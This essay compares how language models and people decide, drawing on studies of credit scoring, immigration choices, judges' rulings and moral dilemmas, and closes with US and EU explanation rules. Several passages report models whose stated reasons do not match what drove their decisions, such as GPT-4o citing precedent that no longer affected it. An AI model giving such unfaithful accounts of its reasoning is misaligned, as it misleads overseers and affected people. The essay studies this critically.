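The models may have departed from the bank's use of these facts because they were trained not to discriminate. That would be welcome, given the doubts about whether the bank's policy deserves copying. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, since the weights are relative and a gain for some cues must lower others. But three models almost stopped using foreign-worker status, which seems too large a change for arithmetic alone to explain.

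The models' resistance to using protected facts can't explain why they remained so unlike the bank. Even with the bank's weights in the prompt, no model's cosine similarity exceeded 0.21. A model that ignored both protected facts but copied the bank's other weights exactly would have had a similarity of about √(1 − 0.16² − 0.13²), or 0.98. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from the other facts. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that the task may be poorly suited to language models.

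### Who should be allowed to immigrate

In a well-known American experiment, people chose which of two invented immigrants the United States should admit. Mao and Zhao (2025), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, gave 10,000 such pairs to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now far behind the best models. The profiles varied at random in nine ways, including education, profession, country of origin and plans for work, so the experiment could separate the effects of facts that usually go together in real files.

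Mao and Zhao report that a doctor was more likely to be selected than an otherwise identical janitor, by 34.9 percentage points for people, 74.7 for GPT-3.5 and 86.8 for GPT-4. This means people would choose the doctor over the janitor about 67% of the time, and GPT-4 would about 93% of the time.

Mao and Zhao see this as a bias towards privileged groups. The fitted weights suggest a more complicated explanation, because most of GPT-4's weights are larger than people's:

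| | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job contract, not still to look for work | +0.61 | +4.39 | 7.2 |
| Once entered illegally, not never visited | −0.59 | −3.80 | 6.4 |
| Doctor, not janitor | +0.74 | +2.68 | 3.6 |
| Graduate degree, not no schooling | +0.89 | +2.45 | 2.8 |
| No plans to work, not still to look for work | −0.86 | −1.40 | 1.6 |
| From Iraq, not India | −0.63 | +0.36 | opposite |

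In this kind of regression, all the weights grow when a decider becomes more consistent, even if the decider's priorities stay the same. The human data also combine many people who disagree with one another, which shrinks the human weights further. Comparing the ratios between weights is therefore safer than comparing their sizes. People give being a doctor 1.2 times as much weight as having a job contract, while GPT-4 gives it only 0.6 times as much, even though GPT-4 chooses doctors more reliably than people do.

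Greater consistency can't fully explain the differences either, because then the numbers in the last column would all be the same. GPT-4 gave far more weight to contracts and legal entry than people did, and it did not share their penalty for Iraqis. The wording may have contributed, since the sample question for people asked which immigrant they would "personally prefer", while the prompt told the models to imagine being an immigration officer.

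### Dividing a fixed amount of time

Some decisions divide a fixed total, such as a budget or a day. An extra hour of work must come from something else, so separate regressions for work and leisure can mislead. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the fixed total into its formula. It compares how 4,307 Americans spent a day with how five older language models predicted a person of the same description would spend it. A bank with a fixed amount to lend faces a similar problem, but its decisions are more consequential.

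Claude 3.7's weights for time at work had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with people's, while Qwen-2.5's similarity was negative for work, leisure and sleep. Apart from two very small racial groups, the largest gaps were for Black and married people. Black respondents had relatively more leisure than white respondents with otherwise similar characteristics, but all five models gave them relatively less. The gap for married people may have arisen because the models were not told who was married. The prompt that Qi and colleagues publish mentions sex, age, race, education and income, but not marriage.

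The researchers also slightly changed the mix of people in the data, without changing how anyone decided. When they altered the racial mix, the weights from ordinary regression changed by about 75%, compared with 15% for their own method. A bank should therefore estimate the officers' weights and the model's weights from the same files. If it took the officers' weights from last year's applicants and the model's from this year's, it might mistake a change in applicants for a difference in policy.

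Finally, Qi and colleagues gave two of the models passages from research on how people spend their time. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.74, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to −0.02.

### What fitted weights can miss

Very different weights can produce similar scores. Dawes points out that if two cues are uncorrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second has a correlation of 0.80 with a formula that does the reverse. The scores can be even more similar when the cues are correlated. The debt lender and the postcode lender use no cue in common, so their weights have a cosine similarity of 0. But high debt and living in Northside had a correlation of 0.94 in the first year, so G is 0.94.

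Regression can still separate the two cues if the lenders follow their rules perfectly, but real officers don't. With a correlation of 0.94, the uncertainty of each weight is about 2.9 times as large as it would be for uncorrelated cues (1 ÷ √(1 − 0.94²)). The bank would need more than eight times as many files to reach the same precision.

Even with uncorrelated cues, estimating weights reliably takes a lot of data. Dawes suggests that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. The court study had 22. The credit study had 30 files per cue, but its method splits a cue such as credit history into a separate yes-or-no fact for each category, which produces several dozen weights, so some of the low similarity in that study may be noise.

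A simple formula also misses interactions, in which the effect of one cue depends on another. It can therefore give missed payments the same weight for an officer who forgives those caused by illness as for one who doesn't. The bank could add a cue for "missed payments and illness", but 20 cues form 190 pairs, and testing them all would require far more files. Mao and Zhao left interactions out partly for this reason. Yet when they interviewed GPT-3.5, its answers included one, in which many earlier visits to the United States could cast doubt on a claim of persecution.

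A formula that adds up weighted facts can fit a person's decisions well even if the person doesn't decide that way. Dawes describes an experiment in which people learned to estimate the values of ellipses. The researchers had set each value by multiplying size, shape and shade in pairs, so each feature's effect depended on the others. Adding the three features with equal weights still gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called formulas of this kind "paramorphic", meaning they can reproduce a person's judgements without describing the thinking behind them.

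People may not use the same weights from one case to the next, and Scholten and colleagues criticise the standard method for assuming that they do. For example, a loan officer might look at missed payments only when an applicant's income is borderline. A single weight would average the files where missed payments mattered with those where the officer never looked at them.

A bank can separate correlated cues by inventing files in which they vary independently, and it can reduce the effect of noise by collecting more decisions. Neither method helps with a cue that nobody thought to code. The officer approved the loan for the van because a note explained that illness had caused the missed payments. If the bank didn't code such notes, its regression would show only that officers were inconsistent about missed payments, and a model that ignored illness could seem to apply the officers' judgement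 more consistently than they did.

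## Changing one fact and watching both decisions

A bank can test whether illness notes affect loan decisions even if it never coded them. It copies the van applicant's file, removes the note about illness from the copy, and compares the decisions on the two versions. Suppose six in ten officers approve the loan with the note and two in ten approve it without, while a model approves it half the time either way. The *shift*, meaning the change in approval rate when the note is included, is +40 percentage points for the officers and zero for the model.

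difference in shifts = (model's approval rate with the note − without it) − (officers' approval rate with the note − without it)

Here the difference is −40 points. This equals the change in signed disagreement, from +30 points without the note to −10 points with it.

An officer who had read one copy would recognise the other, so the bank gives each officer only one, chosen at random. A model keeps no memory between separate runs, so it can judge both. A *factorial experiment* varies several facts in this way and uses every combination of their versions. Two facts with two versions each require four files, and researchers call this a 2 × 2 design.

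Such an experiment gives stronger evidence about reasons than weights fitted to past files, which can't account for facts that nobody coded. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) raises the same problem for courts. The facts of every case differ, so a regression on real rulings can't rule out that an omitted fact explains the result. The two copies of the loan file differ only in the note, so even the facts that nobody coded are the same in both. The four files of a 2 × 2 design also show directly whether the effect of one fact depends on the other. But the experiment tests only the facts that someone chose to vary, and often in only one case.

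### A war-crimes appeal

Momčilo Perišić, the chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, supported the Bosnian Serb army while it attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting those crimes. Its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not shown that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

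Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, turned this case into an experiment. US federal judges, 31 of them in the data used here, had an hour to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction. They received the trial judgment, a statement of agreed facts, the two sides' arguments, the tribunal's statute and one earlier ruling by the appeals chamber. Two things varied:

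- *Precedent*: some judges received a ruling that specific direction is not required, which favours conviction. The others received a ruling that it is required, which favours reversal.
- *Sympathy*: the defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

The two facts distinguish two accounts of how judges decide. According to *formalism*, judges apply legal rules and precedents and ignore everything else. According to *legal realism*, they are also influenced by their sense of justice, their politics or their feelings about the people involved. Both are also views about how judges should decide. A formalist should usually follow the precedent here, but not always, because it was persuasive rather than binding. A realist may follow it too, but is more likely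 to spare the remorseful defendant.

Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn predicted that the precedent would influence the judges more than the defendant would, but the defendant influenced them more. Spamann and Klöhn then ran the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports that the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

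Posner and Saran gave the case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 25 times in each of the four versions. The trial judgment was too long for the model, so GPT-4o first summarised it and the precedent. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
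| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |

In the first and last rows, precedent and sympathy point the same way, so a formalist and a realist should lean towards the same decision. The judges and GPT-4o differ by only 4 and 3 points in those rows. Where precedent and sympathy conflict, they differ by 60 and 16 points, which a test of only the first and last versions would have missed.

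An overall agreement rate would have been just as misleading. Across the four versions, a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen run of GPT-4o agree about 68% of the time on average, while a program that upheld every conviction would agree with the judges about 78% of the time.

Replacing a sympathetic defendant with an unsympathetic one raised the judges' rate of upholding the conviction by 60 percentage points when precedent favoured conviction, and by 5 points when it favoured reversal. GPT-4o's rate fell by 4 and 8 points respectively in the same two conditions, which could easily be chance. Replacing a precedent that favoured reversal with one that favoured conviction raised GPT-4o's rate by 20 to 24 points and the students' by 31.

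These percentages come from very few judges. The 40% is 4 judges out of 10, so the 60-point gap between the judges and GPT-4o depends on six people who voted to reverse. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. When the defendant was sympathetic, judges upheld the conviction less often if precedent favoured conviction (4 of 10) than if it favoured reversal (5 of 6). This stranger result is less secure, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven.

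The defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so the experiment can't show which influenced the judges. Time pressure may have mattered too, since three judges voted to reverse the conviction even though their own explanations supported it. Spamann and Klöhn corrected those votes, and the table uses the corrected data.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. But precedent does affect rulings in some real cases. *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* (Frankenreiter) examined US cases that were already pending when a higher court ruled on a similar question, and found that lower courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule as the higher court had. A lower court usually has to follow the court above it, whereas the judges in the experiments were free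 to depart from the earlier ruling.

### Other models and other prompts

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with seven models at different temperatures. In 12 of the repeats, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', but the gap with the students could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 points on average and from the judges by about 60. A model that followed the precedent every time would differ from the students by about 35 points and from the judges by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro, unlike the students, was probably close to a perfect formalist.

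The exception was GPT-4.1, which came within 7 points of the judges at one temperature. At a slightly lower temperature, the gap was 25 points, and a precedent for conviction made GPT-4.1 *more* likely to reverse. Because the resemblance disappeared after such a small change, it is poor evidence that GPT-4.1 decides as judges do.

Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. In the eight repeats where a model read the full documents, the model was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant in three and less lenient in one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries may have removed the subtle signs of sympathy. This is doubtful, because those signs were in the agreed facts and the two sides' arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

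They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by changing its instructions:

- Asked to predict how 25 judges would vote, GPT-4o answered that 18 would uphold the conviction in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth.
- Told that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, GPT-4o still showed no significant response to sympathy, and its response to precedent disappeared.
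- Asked how five fictional judges with different legal philosophies would rule, it predicted that two would uphold the conviction, two would reverse it and one would abstain. Told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.
- Asked to imagine that it was a subject in a social science experiment, it decided much as before.

The second attempt reduced the average gap between GPT-4o and the judges from 21 points to 18, the smallest gap from any of these prompts. But GPT-4o had moved closer to the judges by ignoring precedent, and the fact that influenced the judges still had no clear effect on its decisions. A developer who looked only at the average gap would have counted this as progress.

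When one prompt asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did make a significant difference. Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o "acted more like a human judge". But they also describe it as endorsing the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often. Unless that description has the defendants the wrong way round, the defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions in the opposite direction from the judges'.

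### Which state's law applies

A war-crimes appeal is an unusual case for a US judge, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) also repeated an experiment that used a more ordinary one. In the original experiment, by Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger is severely injured while a friend is driving, and her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law does not.

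The experiment varied three facts, which made eight versions:

- *The court.* A court in Wyoming follows a rule and applies the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota follows a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both people lived at the time.
- *The accident.* It happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
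- *Sympathy.* Either the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic person.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times with GPT-5. The model always gave the answer that the experimenters considered legally correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on the model's decisions or the judges'.

| | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
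| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

The 52% figure may understate how well the judges did. Most of them happened to get the South Dakota version, and giving the eight versions equal weight raises the figure to 61%. More importantly, Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Judges applying it must consider where the injury and the conduct happened as well as where the people lived, so a judge who chose the law of the accident state may have used legitimate discretion. Only Wyoming's rule provides a clear test, and there the evidence against the judges is three decisions out of 13.

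The design also ties the form of the law to its content. Wyoming's law is a rule that favours the place of the accident, while South Dakota's is a standard that favours the shared home state. If judges simply think the place of the accident should matter most, they will seem to follow rules better than standards. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, always giving the expected answer in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the home state's law whatever the court's doctrine was.

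Measuring a shift doesn't require calling any single decision right or wrong. The judges applied the law of the accident state 77% of the time in Wyoming and 54% of the time in South Dakota, so changing the court shifted their decisions by 23 percentage points, compared with 100 for GPT-5. The direction of the judges' shift suggests that the law had some influence on them, but with only 13 judges in Wyoming, the difference could be due to chance.

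Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of cases, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each did so in 50%. Posner and Saran infer that models are becoming more formalistic as they improve. Gemini 3 Pro's results in both experiments fit that inference.

Changing one fact in a prompt may also lead a model to assume that other facts have changed, a worry Posner and Saran take from work by George Gui and Olivier Toubia. If a prompt mentions that an applicant is ill, for example, the model might assume that the applicant can no longer work full time. Posner and Saran therefore told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and that the facts were varied deliberately, and its answers stayed the same. People can make such assumptions too. Some judges in the war-crimes case may have taken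 remorse as a sign that the defendant had never intended the crimes.

### Are the models better judges or worse ones?

GPT-5 is poorly aligned with human judgement if the federal judges are the benchmark. Formalists would fault the benchmark, because a judge who bends the law for a likeable defendant treats similar cases differently and takes over a decision that belongs to the legislature. Posner and Saran say formalists could cite the bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety and the seriousness of the crime. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could have cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime.

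Realists reply that no legislature can foresee every case. A judge who departs from a rule can prevent a result most people would find absurd or cruel, and this helps the public accept the law. The damages cap is a good example. The judges applied Kansas law, with its cap, in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. The sample is too small to prove that they were avoiding the cap, but the supreme courts of 14 US states have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment.

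Posner and Saran lean towards the realists. They argue that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks it was the better judge must also think that students are better judges than professionals. This argument is weak because students could be better at following a precedent and still be worse at most of a judge's work, such as assessing witnesses or running a trial.

The realist defence is also less convincing for the war-crimes case than for the cap. Remorse may be a good reason for a shorter sentence, but it is hardly a reason to find that someone did not aid a crime. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so they did not defend its influence themselves.

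Other departures from the law look like plain mistakes. In South Dakota, 26 judges gave an answer the experimenters considered wrong, and 14 of them wrote that the two people lived in different states. These 14 had counted the driver's move after the accident, which the law disregards. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, an earlier summary of their work, that AI should support human judges rather than replicate everything they do. That seems right even for a realist. To match the judges in the war-crimes case, a developer would have to train a model to free remorseful defendants more often while citing only precedent to explain its decisions, and few people would accept such a judge.

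### Agreeing on a case and agreeing on a change

The judge experiments produced both kinds of comparison from the same decisions. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* scores them separately for 22 models. Its dilemmas pit a moral rule against some benefit. In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Three variations each change one thing:

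- *Consequences*: killing the leader could also prevent further crimes.
- *Emotion*: a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams.
- *Relationship*: the hostages are your family.

Let P(x) be the share of people, or of a model's answers, that choose to break the rule in the base case x. *Base-case agreement* sorts each P(x) into three classes: break the rule (above 0.6), keep it (below 0.4) and ambiguous (anything between).

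base-case agreement = (dilemmas where model and people fall in the same class) ÷ (all dilemmas)

For a variation v, the shift is

shift = P(v(x)) − P(x)

*Sensitivity agreement* is the rank correlation between the model's shifts and people's shifts across the dilemmas. It is 1 if both sets of shifts rank the dilemmas in the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The comparison with people used 20 dilemmas and 132 participants. All three variations made people more willing to break the rule, by an average of 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for emotion and 8.3 for consequences. Consequences had the largest effect on most models.

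| | Base-case agreement | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The last three columns give sensitivity agreement. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 base cases, but its shifts for consequences and emotion followed people's shifts more closely than most models' did. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 10 base cases, but its shifts for consequences had almost no relation to theirs.

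A model that agrees with people on the base cases is more likely to shift its decisions as people do when one fact changes, though there are clear exceptions. Across the 22 models, the average of a model's three sensitivity scores has a correlation of about 0.6 with its base-case agreement. The study's conclusion that the two kinds of agreement are "largely detached" is therefore too strong.

A rank correlation also ignores the size of the shifts. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, pointing out the harm a ban would prevent shifted people's choices moderately, but some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it. When a dilemma included an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's choices a lot but barely changed the models'.

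Small samples make the individual scores unreliable. Each participant saw only one version of each dilemma, so each version had about 33 people. If they are evenly divided, the standard error of a shift is about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do would then have a sensitivity score well below 1. A bank would need about 200 officers for each version of a file to reduce the error to 5 points. Few banks could do that for one file, but a bank with fewer officers could measure their average response to illness notes by adding and removing such notes in many files.

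## Comparing stated reasons

It takes many decisions to find out experimentally which facts affect an officer or a model, but either can give a stated reason for a single decision. Stated reasons can match or differ whether or not the decisions do, as the loan for the van shows:

| | Same stated reason | Different stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Both approve because illness explains the missed payments. | Both approve, the officer because of the illness and the model because the bank could sell the van if she defaulted. |
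| Different decisions | Both cite her small amount of spare income. The officer thinks it is enough and approves, but the model refuses. | The officer approves because of the illness. The model refuses because many delivery businesses fail. |

An agreement rate counts both cases in the top row as successes and both in the bottom row as failures. The explanations add information about how other applicants might be treated. For example, a model that approved the loan because the bank could sell the van might refuse someone with the same illness who wanted to pay for a training course. If the officer and the model disagree only about how much spare income is enough, the bank could settle the disagreement by setting a figure.

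These predictions depend on the accuracy of the explanations. A language model has learned from many examples of people justifying decisions, so it can write the justification a loan officer would write without deciding as the officer would. Loan officers also know what a good justification looks like, and theirs may leave out what influenced their decisions.

### Judges who did not mention sympathy

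In the war-crimes experiment, judges were more lenient towards a remorseful defendant, but none of them mentioned sympathy when explaining their votes. Posner and Saran counted what the judges, the students and GPT-4o mentioned instead:

| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 61% | 63% | 99% |
| The tribunal's statute | 34% | 46% | 76% |
| Policy, meaning the ruling's effect on future behaviour | 16% | 63% | 0% |
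| Average length in words | 93 | 163 | 145 |

The judges wrote the least, so they had less room to mention anything. After an adjustment for length, they cited precedent almost as often as GPT-4o did, but the precedent had no detectable effect on their votes.

This doesn't prove that any one judge gave a false reason. Each judge saw only one version of the case, so nobody knows how the same judge would have voted on another. One judge upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and wrote that the earlier ruling was well reasoned, which may have been the real reason. The gap between stated and actual reasons appears only across the group of judges. Some may not have noticed that sympathy influenced them, while others may have noticed but thought it improper to write down.

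### Which human reasons should a model match?

If people's stated and operative reasons differ, a developer who wants a model to share people's reasons has to choose between the two. A model that matched the judges' operative reasons would favour remorseful defendants, while matching their stated reasons would mean giving precedent weight that the judges did not give it, which lowers agreement with their decisions. Averaged over the four versions of the case, a program that always followed the precedent would agree with a randomly chosen judge only about 42% of the time, far less often than one that upheld every conviction.

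Stated reasons are the better target when people would not defend what really influenced them. Suppose a loan officer avoids lending in a certain neighbourhood but writes "insufficient income" on the refusals. The officer at least acknowledges that income is a proper ground for refusal and the neighbourhood is not. If alignment means following the standards appropriate to a social role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, the written reason is better evidence of those standards than the refusals are.

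But people also leave out good reasons, because they are in a hurry or find them hard to put into words. The officer who approved the loan for the van might have written only "income sufficient". A model trained on this explanation would not learn that illness can excuse missed payments.

The bank could distinguish these cases by showing officers the pattern in their decisions and asking whether they stand by it. Officers would probably defend approving such loans three times as often when a note mentions illness, but not refusing creditworthy people because of their neighbourhood. Their answers would also be stated reasons, but it would be harder for them to leave out an effect they had just been shown.

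### The same gap in models

GPT-4o's explanations in the war-crimes case were also partly wrong. When Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy, the precedent no longer clearly affected its decisions, but GPT-4o still cited it in 89% of its explanations. The explanations were more accurate about sympathy, since they often acknowledged the defendant's later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

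In the German credit study, Weller and Barkett compared the models' fitted weights with the models' own ratings of each fact's importance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Its fitted weight for that fact was 0.15 before it received the bank's weights and 0.03 afterwards. On this scale, 20 equally important facts would each have a weight of about 0.22 (1 ÷ √20).

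Weller and Barkett don't specify which prompt produced the 56.8%. If the prompt omitted the bank's weights, Claude probably overstated the importance of a fact that did have some influence, since its weight of 0.15 was slightly more than the bank's 0.13. If the prompt included them, Claude rated as highly important a fact that it almost ignored. A rating also describes one file, while a fitted weight summarises hundreds, so the two need not match exactly. Changing only the foreign-worker entry in each file would test the ratings more directly.

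### Reasons given before and after a choice

A language model writes its words in order, so its stated reasoning can influence a decision only if it comes before the decision. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the order changes the reasons that models give.

The study used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. Dozens of models either reasoned step by step and then chose, or chose and then explained. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types. Eight were *consequentialist*, or based on outcomes such as the number of lives saved, and eight were *deontological*, or based on duties or principles such as treating everyone equally. Each set of answers was scored from −1 (every reason was deontological) to +1 (every reason was consequentialist).

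| Dilemmas about | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.36 | +0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Fitness | +0.03 | +0.24 |
| All | +0.05 | +0.23 |

In Samway and colleagues' results, the reasons given before a choice were on average almost evenly balanced between deontological and consequentialist, and those given afterwards leaned moderately towards consequentialist. This is a smaller change than the one they describe, from mainly deontological reasoning to mainly consequentialist explanations.

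Some of this shift may have occurred because the models had different choices to justify. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one 79% of the time if they reasoned first, but only 64% of the time if they chose first. A model that has just saved one doctor instead of five criminals can hardly justify that choice by the number of lives saved, but it can cite the doctor's future contribution to society, which also counts as a consequentialist reason.

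Samway and colleagues also compared how often each model gave a certain type of reason with how often it saved the larger group. The correlation across models was usually stronger when the reasons came before the choice than when they came after it. This suggests that reasoning written in advance reflects a model's decisions better than a later explanation does. But Samway and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't establish what caused the choices, and they cite earlier research in which models did not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they had written.

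Models trained to reason at length before answering did not fit the general pattern. In five of six comparisons, their reasoning appealed to outcomes more than that of a similar ordinary model asked to think step by step. A bank therefore can't assume that two models will reason alike just because both reason before deciding.

### Working out costs from choices

Another way to check a stated reason is to work out what the decisions imply. As with bail, the threshold for refusing a loan depends on how bad it is to lend to someone who defaults compared with refusing someone who would have repaid. Suppose a loan officer says the two mistakes are equally bad, which implies a threshold of 50%, but refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 20%. The decisions imply that a default is four times as bad as a mistaken refusal, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

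Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied this idea to medical diagnosis. They first asked a model for the probability p that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate prompt, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. Let FP be the cost of a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient), FN the cost of a false negative (missing the condition) and D the cost of deferring. The expected costs are then

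diagnose: (1 − p) × FP

rule out: p × FN

defer: D

Suppose FP = 1, FN = 4 and D = 0.5. Ruling out the condition has the lowest expected loss when p is below 12.5%, diagnosing it does when p is above 50%, and deferring does in between. Someone who knew only these two thresholds could work out the ratios between FP, FN and D. At 50%, diagnosing and deferring have the same expected loss, so D is half of FP. At 12.5%, ruling out and deferring have the same expected loss, so FN is eight times D, or four times FP.

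Real choices don't switch so neatly. Yamin and colleagues therefore assumed that a model usually picks the cheapest action but sometimes departs from it at random:

probability of an action = e^(−its expected cost) ÷ (the sum of e^(−expected cost) over all three actions)

They then found the costs that made the model's actual choices most probable. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful here, because doubling all the costs and the amount of randomness would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

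Finally, they asked each model to state its costs, both in general and for particular patients, and checked how many of its decisions each set of costs predicted. The tests covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning.

| Share of decisions predicted by | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Fitted costs |
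|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The models often overstated how much worse it was to miss a condition than to diagnose one wrongly, judging by their own decisions. The fitted costs had an advantage because they were tested on the same decisions they were fitted to. But only two ratios could vary for each model and task, so that advantage is too small to explain the large gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

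The evidence is weaker for Llama. In three of the four tasks, the costs it stated for particular patients predicted more of its decisions than the fitted costs did. This is possible because the fitting method maximises the probability of the choices, not the number predicted correctly. The fitted costs did better only on diabetes, where they predicted 75% of decisions and the stated costs predicted 42%.

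A high score can also be easy to get when a model defers nearly every time, as some did in some tasks, because a very low cost of deferring is enough to predict that. The prompt may have encouraged deferring by asking whether the model *could* make a decision. A model might answer "no" because it has too little information, regardless of the cost it assigns to deferring.

When Yamin and colleagues added a probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive and the fitted costs predicted 85 to 100% of their decisions. These costs also changed, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Fitted costs therefore describe a model with a particular prompt, and a bank would have to estimate them with the prompt it uses.

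The method also assumes that a model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the reports made little difference, but a consistent error would matter more. If a model reported 10% whenever it acted on 20%, the fitted costs would make it seem to give more weight to avoiding a missed condition than it did. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that we can infer preferences from choices only by making assumptions like this one.

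No doctors took part, so the study shows how well models describe their own trade-offs, not whether doctors make the same ones. A bank could use the same method to compare a model with its loan officers by asking both to estimate each applicant's chance of default and then recording which applicants each approves.

### What the law requires

Under the rules for the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give its main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which interprets these rules, says in its official *Comment for 1002.9* that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand its connection with repayment.

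A lender can't give a vague answer that simply cites its internal policies or a failure to reach the required score, according to the rule quoted in a post in the bankers' forum thread *reg b adverse action*. It also can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if that wasn't the factor it used, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates on August 24, 2026.

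To find the reasons for a refusal under a traditional scoring system, the CFPB suggests, among other methods, comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 40 points for income and 30 for payment history, and a refused applicant gets 35 and 12. Payment history is the main reason because the shortfall is 18 points, compared with 5 for income.

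A language model doesn't award points that the bank can look up, and the explanation it writes may be wrong. A bank that relied on Claude's ratings in the credit study, for example, might tell many applicants that foreign-worker status had counted heavily against them when it had hardly mattered. The bank would have better evidence for its letter if it changed the facts in a file one at a time and checked how the model's decision changed.

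Under the rules, a lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. An officer and a model could therefore give the same legally sufficient reason while treating the fact in opposite ways. When an officer decides, the reasons must relate to factors the officer "actually reviewed", but an officer can review a fact without being influenced by it. The law doesn't require the lender to test whether a different fact would have changed the officer's mind.

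The European Union has a newer right to an explanation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, people affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The unsigned guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, explains that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, whereas Article 22 of the EU's data protection law covers only fully automated decisions.

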